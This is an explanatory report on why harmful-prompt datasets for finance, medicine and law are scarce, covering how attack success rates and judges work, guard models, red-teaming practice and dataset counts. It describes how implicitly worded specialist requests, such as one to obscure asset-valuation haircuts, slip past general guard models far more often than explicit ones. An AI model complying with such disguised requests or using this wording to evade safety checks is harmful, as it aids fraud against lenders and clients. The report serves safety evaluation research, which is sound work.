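# Domain-specific harmful-prompt datasets: why they are scarce, what they cost to build by hand, and what their absence does to safety tests

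## What is a harmful-prompt dataset, and what makes one domain-specific?

A *harmful prompt* is a request that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, should refuse or redirect because a useful answer would help cause harm or breach a professional duty. A harmful-prompt dataset is a collection of these requests. Developers and researchers send them to a model and count how often it complies. One of the best-known datasets is AdvBench, a list of 520 prompts on general harms. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on this sort of testing in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that researchers reused AdvBench more than any other dataset.

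A *domain-specific prompt* is a harmful prompt whose wording or harm depends on the knowledge or rules of a field such as finance, medicine, law or chemistry. Many tests exist for language models in these fields, but most don't measure how a model responds to such prompts. LegalBench and FinQA, for instance, check whether a model reasons correctly about law or financial reports. WMDP comes closer, with multiple-choice questions on hazardous science. But as *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out, these questions are harmless by design, so they cannot directly show whether a model would refuse a dangerous request.

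### One test run

A run has four parts: a prompt, the model's answer, a judge and a score. The tester takes a prompt from the set and sends it to the model under fixed settings, which include any standing instructions from the operator and the degree of randomness in the answers. The model answers. The *judge*, a person or another program, reads the answer against the prompt and records a 1 if the answer is harmful and a 0 if it is not. When the tester has worked through the whole set, the marks give the *attack success rate*, or ASR:

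ASR = number of harmful answers ÷ number of prompts

If a model gives harmful answers to 12 of 200 prompts, its attack success rate (ASR) is 12/200, or 6%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write L for the model, P for a prompt and J for the judge, and define the ASR as the average of J(L(P); P) over the set. A prompt counts as an attack even if the tester types it in plainly, with no trick to get round the model's defences. Testers can also send each prompt many times and count a success if any of the answers is harmful. Extra attempts can only raise the rate, so an ASR from one attempt per prompt and an ASR from fifty are different quantities.

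The share of answers counted as harmful depends heavily on the judge. Of the 76 papers in the review by Wan and colleagues, 39 used a ready-made classifier, 35 a language model with judging instructions, 14 a list of refusal phrases and 13 human readers, often in combination. The reviewers then gave eight automatic judges the same answers. Of 520 answers from Llama-3, an open model from Meta, the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark labelled 1.9% harmful, OpenAI's moderation tool 7.7% and a human annotator 5.0%. The moderation tool flagged 34 answers that the annotator passed. Nearly all of these appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 answers that the annotator labelled harmful, most of them on topics such as fake news and fake reviews.

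The human figure is also limited because it comes from one person. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator with programming experience can tell whether a piece of code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Specialist prompts all raise this problem, because whoever judges the answer needs to know the field about as well as whoever wrote the question.

Some tests use a graded scale instead of a yes or no. In *TRIDENT*, Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) had two language models mark each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and averaged the two marks. A model that refuses everything would get the best possible score on this scale, as it would on ASR. Testers can guard against this by also giving the model legitimate requests and counting *over-refusals*, where it refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Hui and colleagues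 did this and saw no clear increase in over-refusals.

An ASR describes the prompts in the set, but people who quote one usually want to know about the wider range of requests the set represents. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat it as an estimate, like the survival rate in a clinical trial, which doctors apply to patients outside the trial. Such an estimate is reliable only to the extent that the sample resembles the population. An ASR of 6% on 200 requests about burglary and bombs is weak evidence of how the same model would respond to a banker who wants help inflating a valuation.

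### Field and wording

Descriptions of these datasets often conflate a prompt's field, which can be general or specialist, with its wording, which can be explicit or implicit. An *explicit* prompt states its harmful aim plainly, whereas the reader of an *implicit* prompt must infer the aim from context or specialist knowledge. Both kinds of prompt can occur in general and specialist fields.

| | Explicit wording | Implicit wording |
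|---|---|---|
| **General field** | A request for help with a burglary, with burglary named as the aim | A question about when a certain neighbour is usually out, from someone who has mentioned a grudge |
| **Specialist field** | A fund manager's request for help deceiving clients about losses, with the deception stated | A request to make a large valuation discount less visible, which sounds like routine bookkeeping |

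Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *StealthGraph*, describe implicit prompts as ones that convey their intent through domain knowledge, which ties the wording to the field. Readers can separate the effects of wording and field using their data. They had a language model write explicit and implicit prompts on medicine, finance, law and education, then tested them on six models. The explicit prompts had an average attack success rate of 15%, within the 5% to 24% range of the three general datasets used for comparison. The implicit prompts reached 62%.

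Indirect wording made a large difference in this experiment, while a specialist subject made little difference by itself. Part of the gap arose because the pipeline favoured implicit prompts that had already drawn a harmful answer from a model. The comparison also includes no set designed to be both general and implicit.

### The "haircut" example

A *guard model* is a classifier, separate from the main model, that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. It can block or flag a message without any change to the main model. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, built one for finance, medicine and law. To show why it is needed, they give the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations.

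In finance, a haircut is the percentage a lender takes off the value of an asset offered as security for a loan. The European Central Bank (ECB) applies haircuts when it lends to commercial banks, and its *What are haircuts* gives the example of a government bond worth €1 million. With a 20% haircut, a bank can borrow €0.8 million against the bond. This protects the lender because, if the borrower fails to repay, the bond's price may have dropped by the time the lender sells it. Assets that are riskier or harder to sell quickly get larger haircuts. In one of the ECB's examples, bank loans get a 40% haircut and government bonds get 5%.

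A high haircut is therefore a warning that an asset may sell for less than its listed price. Suppose a company holds €1 million of loans that deserve a 40% haircut but passes them off as deserving 5%. A lender would then count them as €950,000 of security instead of €600,000, and could lose the difference if the company defaulted.

Little of this is obvious from the wording of the request, which names no crime, weapon or victim, and most people don't know the financial meaning of "haircut". Choi and colleagues write that a general-purpose guard might let the request through because it would probably not recognize that meaning either. But the verb "obscure" is a clue even to a layperson, and a banker would see the purpose at once, so whether a prompt counts as implicit depends partly on who is reading it.

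A guard model faces the same problem. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes two ways of instructing a safety classifier. In the simpler one, the classifier only labels the prompt safe or harmful. In the other, it first infers the user's intent and then uses that to label the prompt. The label for the haircut request depends on this extra step, which doesn't help if the classifier cannot interpret the word "haircut".

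Choi and colleagues compared general guards on public and specialist prompts using the F1 score, which runs to 100 and drops both when a classifier misses harmful prompts and when it flags harmless ones. The results varied widely between guards. ShieldGemma averaged 68 on public prompt sets and 17 on the specialist set, while Llama Guard 3 went from 79 to 71. WildGuard scored 84 on both, so specialist language did not lower its result, although ExpGuard, which was trained on specialist data, reached 93. These results support the claim that general guards may miss harmful specialist prompts, but not that all of them do.

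### Vocabulary, codes of conduct and hazards

The haircut request depends on technical vocabulary. Some technical terms are everyday words with a second meaning inside a profession, and others are words that outsiders have never met. A reader who doesn't know the term in that sense can't see the harm in the request. Choi and colleagues built their specialist prompts around 2,646 such terms from finance, healthcare and law.

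A prompt can also be specialist when every word in it is ordinary. A doctor might want help keeping a test result from a patient, or an investment adviser might want to show clients only the profitable years. A model should refuse these requests because the professional owes a duty to the patient or client. Professional codes of conduct spell out such duties, and Hui and colleagues based their standard of harm on three codes: those of the CFA Institute for investment professionals, the American Medical Association and the American Bar Association. Annotators with knowledge of each field matched every candidate prompt to a particular clause and threw out those that were vague or matched none. The expected answer is always a refusal, with a redirection or an explanation of the duty if needed. The codes were written for people, but Hui and colleagues extend them to language models by counting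 a model's help as unsafe if the act would violate the professional's duties.

SoSBench starts instead from hazardous expert knowledge. Jiang and colleagues collected terms that the US government, United Nations bodies and other authorities class as dangerous, and used them in 3,000 prompts across chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. These prompts may state their harmful aim plainly, but a non-expert lacks the training to recognise the thing named. Jiang and colleagues contrast them with older safety tests such as AdvBench, whose prompts take very little knowledge to understand. *SciHazard* (2026) also starts from realistic misuse, and covers twelve disciplines, including law, economics and sociology.

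The choice of starting point affects what counts as harm. The bank employees who checked ExpGuard's financial prompts marked a prompt unsafe only if it clearly sought illegal conduct or a way round the law. For TRIDENT, breaching a single clause in a professional code was enough. A request for help with a one-sided but lawful sales pitch could therefore count as harmful in TRIDENT and safe in ExpGuard, even if the experts agreed on the facts. Many real requests also mix the sources. A question about concealing a drug's side effects from trial patients would involve medical terms, a professional duty and possibly a hazardous substance.

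### Fixed test sets and open-ended red-teaming

A dataset provides a fixed test in which every model gets the same prompts. *Red-teaming* is the wider practice of testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, separates open-ended red-teaming from benchmark tests with predetermined prompts. Red-teamers tailor their prompts to the model and adjust them as they go, probing further where an early answer suggests a weakness. They can also follow changes in how people talk about a harm, which a fixed list misses until someone revises it. However, models tested with different prompts do not have comparable scores. In practice, researchers use the term more loosely, and many papers presented as red-teaming use a stock list such as AdvBench.

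*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on experience at Microsoft, argues that safety benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team can explore unfamiliar ones and help to define them. What the team finds depends on who is in it, so *Reality Check* (2025) calls for diverse backgrounds and domain expertise. A team without a banker would be unlikely to think of the haircut request. A domain-specific dataset is useful mainly because, once a banker has written the prompt down, testers who know nothing about collateral can use it on every new model, although they may still need a banker to judge the answers.

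Fixed sets also differ in where their prompts come from. A specialist may write them by hand. A *machine-written* prompt comes from a language model, even if a person checks it afterwards. A *naturalistic* prompt comes from, or closely follows, what real users type. Choi and colleagues, for example, drew some of their general prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large collections of real conversations with chatbots. Where the prompts come from affects a test's *realism*, meaning how closely its requests, users and consequences match those of a deployed model. Developers can train a model on any prompts that are public, and a good score on those prompts is then weak evidence of how the model handles new requests. A *hidden test set*, which its builders keep unpublished, avoids that problem, but outsiders cannot inspect its prompts.

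## How few domain-specific datasets are there?

In *StealthGraph*, published in January 2026, Zheng and colleagues write that domain-specific datasets of harmful prompts "remain scarce" and still depend largely on manual work. One way to test this claim is to count the datasets, starting with *SafetyPrompts*, in which Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first systematic review of open safety datasets for language models. Their count ends in December 2024, so it provides a baseline for later releases.

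### The SafetyPrompts count

Röttger and colleagues included text datasets that anyone can download from GitHub or Hugging Face. They defined safety broadly, from social bias to malicious instructions, but excluded tests of general ability and datasets for models that write code. A keyword search would have returned thousands of papers and still missed datasets whose creators never use the word "safety". So they posted a list of 44 datasets online in January 2024 and asked other researchers, through Twitter and Reddit, what was missing. The replies added 51 datasets, and the references in the papers behind those 95 led to another 49, for a total of 144. Two of the reviewers looked at every candidate, but the team still expects to have missed some.

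Safety datasets in general are plentiful and growing in number. Nine of the 144 date from 2020 or earlier, 16 from 2021, 17 from 2022, 43 from 2023 and 59 from 2024.

It is harder to tell how many of the datasets concern a profession. Röttger and colleagues sort them by purpose: 53 cover safety broadly, 25 cover it narrowly, 33 measure social bias, 23 deal with moral and social values, and 10 have other uses, such as building moderation filters. "Narrow" here refers to one aspect of safety, such as a model's tendency to flatter its user, not to a professional field. None of the five categories is a field, so the totals don't show how many datasets cover medicine or finance. The review does describe a specialist set on cyberattacks, for which Bhatt and colleagues (2023) used a language model to expand a small number of expert-written instructions to 1,000 prompts.

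People wrote 70 of the review's 144 datasets by hand, and the same people usually wrote the accompanying paper. They published mainly at conferences on computational linguistics and machine learning, which suggests that few were practising doctors or lawyers, although the review doesn't record professions. Handwritten datasets tend to be small, and the smallest has 40 prompts. Another 26 datasets come from templates, which are sentences with gaps that a program fills with different words. Language models generated all of the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets published since the start of 2023.

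Very few of the 144 datasets are naturalistic. In a small share, crowdworkers or contestants in online competitions held something like a normal conversation with a model. Röttger and colleagues doubt that templates and generated text can reproduce the messiness of real requests. They also point out that tests built around determined attackers leave out vulnerable users who mean no harm. That gap matters in fields such as medicine, where many people who ask risky questions are simply ill or worried.

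### What developers report when they release a model

To see whether developers use the datasets that exist, Röttger and colleagues also looked at the 50 highest-ranked entries on Chatbot Arena as of 25 July 2024. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The 50 entries came from 29 releases, and developers had published at least one numerical safety result for 16 of those releases.

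Only 14 open safety datasets appeared in those reports. Eight releases used the most popular one, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Six used BBQ, a test of social bias. Three other datasets, on toxic text and general red-team attacks, appeared in three releases each. None of these five datasets covers a professional field.

Developers may still have tested for specialist harms. In 11 of the 16 releases with safety results, the developer used undisclosed private data, and the reports on Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3 contained no results on open safety datasets. Some of the private tests may well include prompts by bankers or physicians, but outsiders can't count them. The survey is also more than two years old and predates most of the specialist sets below.

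### Specialist sets in medicine and finance

By 2024, medicine had its own dataset, MedSafetyBench, which tests whether a model gives harmful medical answers. It defines harm using the American Medical Association's principles of ethics, according to *PolicyAlign* (2026). Hui and colleagues call MedSafetyBench a first step, limited to healthcare and with little human annotation. CARES followed in 2025, with adversarial and ambiguous prompts based on clinical situations.

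*Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025) takes the patient's perspective. Its dataset, PatientSafetyBench, has 466 short questions in five categories: dangerous advice, overconfident or mistaken diagnosis, unlicensed practice of medicine, health misinformation and discrimination. A patient who asks such a question may have no bad intention, and the danger is that the chatbot acts as a doctor without being one. Two more medical datasets came out in the summer of 2026. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) introduced MedHarm, which has 1,100 high-risk queries, and *MedFailBench* (2026) is clinician-built and open-source, according to its subtitle.

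These sets are small compared with HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) tests models on both HealthBench and PatientSafetyBench. HealthBench measures how well a model answers medical questions in realistic situations. It isn't a harmful-prompt dataset, so it doesn't belong in this count, but it shows that doctors will take part in large evaluation projects.

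The largest body of financial prompts typed by people comes from the data company Bloomberg. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 10,400 inputs at four red-teaming events for *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*. The participants, who had backgrounds in computer security, AI engineering and finance, tried to draw unsafe answers from working systems that answer questions using news and company filings. For most of the inputs, at least three trained annotators each gave a label, and the majority decided. Two subject specialists labelled another 2,337 examples, including some of the systems' answers. In all, 5,898 inputs counted as unsafe.

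Much of this material isn't specific to finance. The annotators sorted the unsafe inputs by type of risk, and two of the types explicitly concern financial services. One is misconduct, such as market manipulation, and the other is a loss of impartiality, for instance when a user asks whether to buy a certain fund today. That question is innocent, but a regulated firm may not be free to answer it. Together the two types account for at most 1,527 of the unsafe inputs, or about a quarter. The largest group, with 1,687, is attempts to make the system ignore its restrictions. The rest includes defamation, offensive language, disclosure of confidential or personal data, and off-topic questions. Gehrmann and colleagues don't list the data among their paper's contributions, which are an analysis of existing risk categories, a new set of categories for finance and a test of guard models.

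### Specialist prompts inside larger benchmarks

Some specialist prompts are part of general benchmarks. *AILuminate* (2025), from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, covers twelve hazards, including "specialized advice" on elections, finance, health and law. The benchmark has a practice set for developers and an official set for grading models, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. If the specialized-advice prompts were split equally among the four subjects, each would have 250 per set. MLCommons has published a tenth of the practice set, shares the rest on request and keeps the official set hidden.

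Three outside suppliers provided most of the prompts, and MLCommons scored the bidders partly on previous work and expertise. The prompts represent two kinds of user: one who asks directly for something hazardous, and one who knows a little about AI safety and adds a misleading excuse. Neither kind is a professional misusing their specialist knowledge.

Under the marking rule, an answer with financial, medical, legal or electoral advice is acceptable only if it includes a disclaimer, for example that the advice may be unreliable and that the user should see a professional. Annotators ignore whether the advice is correct, so a wrong dosage with a disclaimer would normally pass. The "haircut" request would fit better under another of the twelve hazards, nonviolent crime, which includes fraud and money laundering. Gehrmann and colleagues accept the disclaimer rule as a baseline for general-purpose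 models but doubt that it matches the rules for investment firms, which owe duties to their clients. MLCommons treats specialised advice as a hazard that depends on context, and users of the standard can switch the category off.

In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a much larger dataset, with over 100,000 items. They gathered over 150 official policy documents in eight areas: finance, law, education, cybersecurity, code generation, human resources, social media and general regulation. The finance documents include a report from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, and the law documents include rules from American bar associations. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from these documents and had language models write examples that break a rule, along with harmless examples on the same topic. The dataset has about 100 items per rule, many of them the same kind of violation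 recast as a statement, a question or a conversation, so its size overstates the variety of harms.

The table puts these sets beside the ones that the report has already introduced.

| Dataset | Fields | Size | Source of the prompts | Checking and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT, by Hui and colleagues | Finance, law, medicine | 2,635 harmful prompts (911, 887 and 837) | Language models | Three experts had to agree on each prompt; open |
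| ExpGuardTest, by Choi and colleagues | Finance, law, medicine | 2,275 examples, harmful and harmless | Language models | Experts labelled the examples; open |
| StealthGraph, by Zheng and colleagues | Education, finance, law, medicine | Expandable by running the published code again | Language models | Other language models filter the prompts; open |
| Poly-Guard, by Kang and colleagues | Cybersecurity, education, finance, law and four more | Over 100,000 items, harmful and harmless | Language models | Each harmful item breaks a rule from an official policy; open |
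| SoSBench, by Jiang and colleagues | Biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics, psychology | 3,000 harmful prompts | Hazardous terms from regulations | Official definitions decide what is hazardous |
| Bloomberg red-teaming data, by Gehrmann and colleagues | Finance | 10,400 inputs, of which 5,898 unsafe | People at four events, some with a finance background | Trained annotators, and specialists for part of the data; in-house |
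| Specialised advice in *AILuminate* | Elections, finance, health, law | 1,000 prompts in each of two sets | Three main outside suppliers | Disclaimer rule for answers; a tenth of the practice set is open |

Medicine has the most coverage. Five of the seven rows include it, and at least five further datasets cover only medicine. Finance appears in six rows and law in five, but law has no dataset of its own. Education appears only in StealthGraph and Poly-Guard. SoSBench is the main dataset for chemistry and biology, although SciHazard also tests for scientific misuse. Poly-Guard and an older dataset by Bhatt and colleagues cover cybersecurity. The table is not exhaustive, and a search confined to law or cybersecurity would probably find more.

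Several of these datasets also share sources. TRIDENT and MedSafetyBench both define medical harm by the American Medical Association's principles, and TRIDENT and Poly-Guard draw on the American Bar Association. Datasets based on the same code are likely to miss the same kinds of misconduct, such as those the code mentions only in passing.

### Claims to be first

Papers in this field often claim to be the first of their kind, which suggests that few such datasets exist. Jiang and colleagues call SoSBench the first hazard-focused benchmark on the misuse of science that is based on regulations and covers several subjects. Kang and colleagues call Poly-Guard the first massive multi-domain guardrail dataset based on safety policies. Corbeil and colleagues believe they are the first to define safety criteria for medical models by red-teaming from the perspectives of patients, clinicians and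 general users.

Hui and colleagues describe TRIDENT as "one of the first" systematic resources on safety in law and finance in their abstract, but as the first of its kind in those two fields in their list of contributions. Choi and colleagues (2026) call the data behind ExpGuard the first safety moderation dataset tailored to specialised domains.

Taken literally, Choi and colleagues' claim is wrong, because TRIDENT and Poly-Guard had both covered finance and law in 2025. TRIDENT tests whether a model refuses, whereas a moderation dataset is used to train and test guard models. But Poly-Guard is also a dataset for guard models, and it came out nine months before ExpGuard. ExpGuard is still new in its focus on technical vocabulary, its expert labels and its inclusion of medicine.

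TRIDENT's claim also needs a qualifier, because the financial data of Gehrmann and colleagues dates from the same year, as does Poly-Guard, whose legal rules come partly from bar associations. Hui and colleagues' narrower claim, that TRIDENT is the first benchmark to test models in law and finance against professional codes of conduct, is easier to defend. Even that claim depends on how much the difference between testing a model and testing its guard matters.

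These claims are poor evidence of how many datasets exist, since authors can usually add a condition that no earlier work meets. But all five date from between May 2025 and March 2026, so work on specialist prompts is recent and much of it probably went on in parallel. This helps explain why Zheng and colleagues, writing in the middle of this period, name TRIDENT as the main earlier effort and still find little work in the field.

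### Languages other than English

The shortage is more obvious in languages other than English. Of the 144 datasets in the SafetyPrompts review, 113 (78.5%) are only in English. Ten are only in Chinese, and Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean and Swedish have one each. The other 16 combine English with other languages. One of these covers 106 languages, but its test cases were automatically translated from English. The remaining 143 datasets together cover 31 languages.

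*AILuminate* also started in English only, with French, Hindi and Simplified Chinese versions planned. Choi and colleagues work at a Korean university and a Korean bank, but the specialist prompts they print as examples are in English.

Translation solves only part of the problem for domain-specific prompts, because whether a request is harmful can depend on a country's laws or professional codes. TRIDENT's legal prompts, for example, rest on American rules about conflicts of interest and confidentiality. A fluent Korean translation would still test for breaches of American rules. Gehrmann and colleagues allow for this by including a category in their list of financial risks for whatever the local jurisdiction requires.

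Chinese is the best documented case. In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the scarcity of native Chinese harmful prompts as one reason for building a new dataset. They also criticize the existing Chinese sets as coarse or small, with too few indirect requests that use homophones, allusions and euphemisms. Chinese ranks second in the SafetyPrompts count, but its ten datasets are few for a language with so many speakers.

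Yu and colleagues sort harms into 31 types based on Chinese regulations and the country's civil code. Some of these, such as violations of "core socialist values", have no counterpart in Western lists. The raw material was only partly Chinese, however. They searched Quora and X as well as the Chinese platform Weibo, using keywords in both languages, and machine-translated the English texts into Chinese. The test set has 51,745 items, all aimed at general safety in Chinese. CHILLGuard therefore eases the shortage for the language but does little for a bank or hospital in China that wants to test a model on its own field.

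### What is scarce

The sets named so far number fourteen, counting *AILuminate*'s specialised advice as one. That is few compared with the 31 public red-team datasets that Wu and Wei (2026) could draw on for general harms alone in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, but too many to call "scarce" without a qualifier. Lack of open access isn't the main problem either, since at least five of the fourteen are free to use.

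A large number of datasets does not guarantee good tests either. Wu and Wei study probes, small classifiers that detect harmful content from a language model's internal activity. They found existing safety datasets either too small for their purpose or too easy. On some public sets, a probe scored almost perfectly after only 32 labelled examples, and on many of them the wording alone reveals the label. Their work concerns general harms, but it is a reason not to treat the number of datasets as a measure of what testers can learn from them.

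Specialists have written far fewer of these prompts than they have checked. Zheng and colleagues cite TRIDENT as an example of manual or semi-automated construction, but language models wrote its prompts and experts only decided which to keep. Experts did, however, write the starting material for the cyberattack set, and some of Bloomberg's red-teamers came from finance. MedFailBench may be another exception. Gehrmann and colleagues had subject specialists write 649 questions from scratch, but these were ordinary business queries, written to test whether a guard model blocks legitimate work.

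Naturalistic prompts are even rarer. Bloomberg's participants wrote their own prompts for working systems, but they were trying to break those systems, which most users are not. Yu and colleagues came closer to everyday use, with 46,742 prompts that real users had sent to Chinese services. They used most of these only as examples for machine-written variants and kept 3,697 in their original form. Of those, 3,100 were benign, which leaves at most 597 real harmful prompts in a collection of more than 450,000 items, and they are not specific to any profession.

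Maintenance is the least common feature. Datasets need it because laws, codes of conduct and professional slang change, and public prompts can end up in training data. MLCommons had reserve prompts written that it can rotate into the official set if models begin to overfit. The other datasets in the table came out with research papers, which don't commit anyone to revising the data.

No dataset in the table is open, written by specialists, naturalistic and maintained all at the same time. The material for a better one probably exists, since companies that run chatbots for banks, hospitals and law firms receive real specialist requests every day. But those requests contain confidential details about patients and clients, so the companies have a strong reason not to publish them.

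## Why do public datasets concentrate on explicit harms?

Zheng and colleagues write that most public datasets of harmful prompts consist of explicit requests. They name several, including AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and HarmfulQA, but don't give a count. The SafetyPrompts review doesn't confirm or refute this, because it sorts datasets by purpose and not by how explicit the prompts are. Zheng and colleagues' own tests offer some support, with low attack success rates of 7% for AdvBench and 5% for Do-Not-Answer, though HarmfulQA reached 24%.

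The evidence on causes is also indirect. It comes from interviews, publication counts, studies of how well experts agree, and tests of safety classifiers.

### Builders trained in computer science

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who work with datasets for red-teaming language models. Twelve had created their own datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. To recruit them, the researchers searched Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets, and Papers with Code, which links papers to software. They found 107 people with suitable projects, ranked them by downloads, citations and similar measures, and invited the top 76.

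All 22 participants had a background in computer science. None reported red-teaming with experts from outside the field, although one had worked with biologists on drug discovery. Some saw the need for such experts. A postdoctoral researcher said that machines can't reliably judge an answer about making poison gas, and that professionals should check its accuracy.

The interviewees' training also affected what they wanted from a prompt. Twenty of them treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible texts to find ones that make a model fail. Explicit requests suit this kind of research because someone with a new attack technique needs prompts that the model normally refuses in order to show that the technique changes its behaviour. If a model answers 7% of the prompts without the technique, there is plenty of room to raise that rate. The implicit prompts of Zheng and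 colleagues already succeeded 62% of the time, which leaves much less room. Neither paper makes this connection, but it would help explain why explicit requests remain popular even though models have learned to refuse them.

The interview sample was limited. Fifteen interviewees were PhD students and one was still at high school. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry, but only three agreed to take part, so we can learn little from the interviews about how companies build their private tests. They are a better guide to public datasets, which come mostly from universities. In the SafetyPrompts review, Röttger and colleagues found that 69 of the 144 datasets had only academic or non-profit authors, and another 45 had authors from both academia and industry.

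It is fairly clear that computer scientists build most public datasets, but less clear that this is why the prompts are explicit. The study had no doctors or lawyers for comparison, and Zheng and colleagues, who all work in software and computing departments, produced implicit prompts in four professional fields. Still, a team without specialists has to find some other way to check such prompts. Choi and colleagues solved this by including co-authors who work in finance, which isn't an option for every academic group.

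### Reuse of older datasets

Researchers increasingly build new datasets from old ones. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets from 2024 (57.6%) took some or all of their content from earlier datasets, up from 10 of 43 (23.3%) in 2023. Ten of the 34 had no original content. One of these, QHarm, comes entirely from a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022.

Reusing a dataset makes results easier to compare. Suppose a paper reports that a defence cuts the attack success rate on AdvBench from 40% to 10%. A researcher with a rival defence will want to use AdvBench too. If they used a new set of banking prompts and got 8%, nobody could tell whether the defence was better or the prompts were easier to defend against. One of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had chosen a dataset because earlier papers in his research community used it. Two others said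 few datasets were available when they did their work.

Researchers who reuse a dataset usually adopt its definition of harm too. BeaverTails, for example, is a collection of questions and answers in 14 categories of harm, and anyone who samples from it starts with those categories. The interviewees rarely questioned such definitions, though one PhD student removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with the labels. Sampling can narrow the range of harms further. Another student chose mostly requests for illegal advice, which he called "most important and most straightforward", and gave less weight to fake news about celebrities.

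Two interviewees complained that the old datasets are repetitive. One said that BeaverTails has more than 100 harmful actions but that most of its sentences reword the same action. The other said that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. These are impressions, not measurements. But if a dataset does contain fifty versions of one request about bombs, a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest, and its low attack success rate would then rest on much less evidence than the number of prompts suggests.

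Reuse has clearly risen, but its effect on wording is not well documented. Röttger and colleagues counted all kinds of safety datasets, including tests of social bias, so their percentages don't show how often explicit prompts passed from one set to the next. They interpret the rise in reuse as a sign that the field is maturing. Reuse also cannot explain why the early datasets were explicit. If researchers had started with logs of real conversations, reuse would now be spreading naturalistic prompts.

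The wish for comparable results hasn't led everyone to the same few datasets either. Röttger and colleagues found 26 open safety datasets across nine popular benchmarks, and 17 of them appeared in only one benchmark. Developers seem more attached to older material. The five datasets they used most often in their release reports all date from 2020 or 2022.

### Agreement on what counts as harmful

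The people who build and use a dataset have to agree on whether a prompt is harmful and whether a model's answer to it is harmful. The first decision is easy when a prompt is explicit, because the user has stated the aim. A breach of professional duty can be harder to label, because whether something counts as a breach may depend on who runs the chatbot.

Gehrmann and colleagues give an example from American finance. An investment adviser may have a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests before the firm's. A broker must act in private customers' best interest but is not a full fiduciary, and a looser standard applies when brokers deal with institutions. The same recommendation might therefore break the rules at one firm and be acceptable at another. Gehrmann and colleagues leave the exact definitions in their list of risks open so that each firm can adapt them to its product and jurisdiction.

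Even experts in the same profession can disagree about an answer. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) collected 360 answers from four language models to invented prompts about mental-health problems. After a 90-minute training session, three certified psychiatrists independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as the severity of possible harm, correctness and empathy.

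The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters and measurement error. Perfect agreement gives 1, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. The eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries", or how clearly the chatbot acknowledges its limits. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A second was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. The first gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the second gave a 4. Both applied their own standard consistently, so the average of their scores would reflect neither psychiatrist's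 judgment.

These results show that professional judgements can be hard to reconcile, but the study did not test whether judgements about explicit, general harms such as burglary are easier to reconcile. Within mental health, the psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although suicide is the more obvious danger. Jafari and colleagues suggest that clinicians differ in how much risk they tolerate and in how firmly they think a chatbot should direct the user.

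Clinicians can agree much more when questions are narrower. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a safety test for mental-health chatbots in which practising clinicians rate simulated conversations. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77. Jafari and colleagues used a different statistic, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. The developers of the test had narrowed the questions and arranged them as a flow chart, and they credit these changes with helping human experts and automatic judges to agree.

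In the related validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-4o reached an agreement of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus. In the ratings on boundaries, which dealt with concrete acts, GPT-4o marked three answers as highly harmful, two because the chatbot shared information about suicide methods and one because it diagnosed the user. People can probably agree more easily on whether a chatbot made a diagnosis than on whether it was clear enough about its limits.

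*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) also reports substantial agreement among raters, who judged answers to users with symptoms of psychosis. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria, but the raters were not specialists. Their agreement shows that the criteria were clear, but not that specialists would have given the same ratings. Automatic judges may do badly without such criteria. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) tested four language models as judges and classed all four as unreliable on safety, possibly because they lacked specialist knowledge.

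General harms cause disputes too. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues spoke to researchers who were unsure whether a model violates copyright by providing the lyrics to an Ed Sheeran song, or whether a prompt about smoking cannabis is harmful when the law differs between countries. Another researcher didn't know how to score instructions for a bomb that wouldn't work. The request for a bomb is easy to label, but only someone with technical knowledge can judge the answer.

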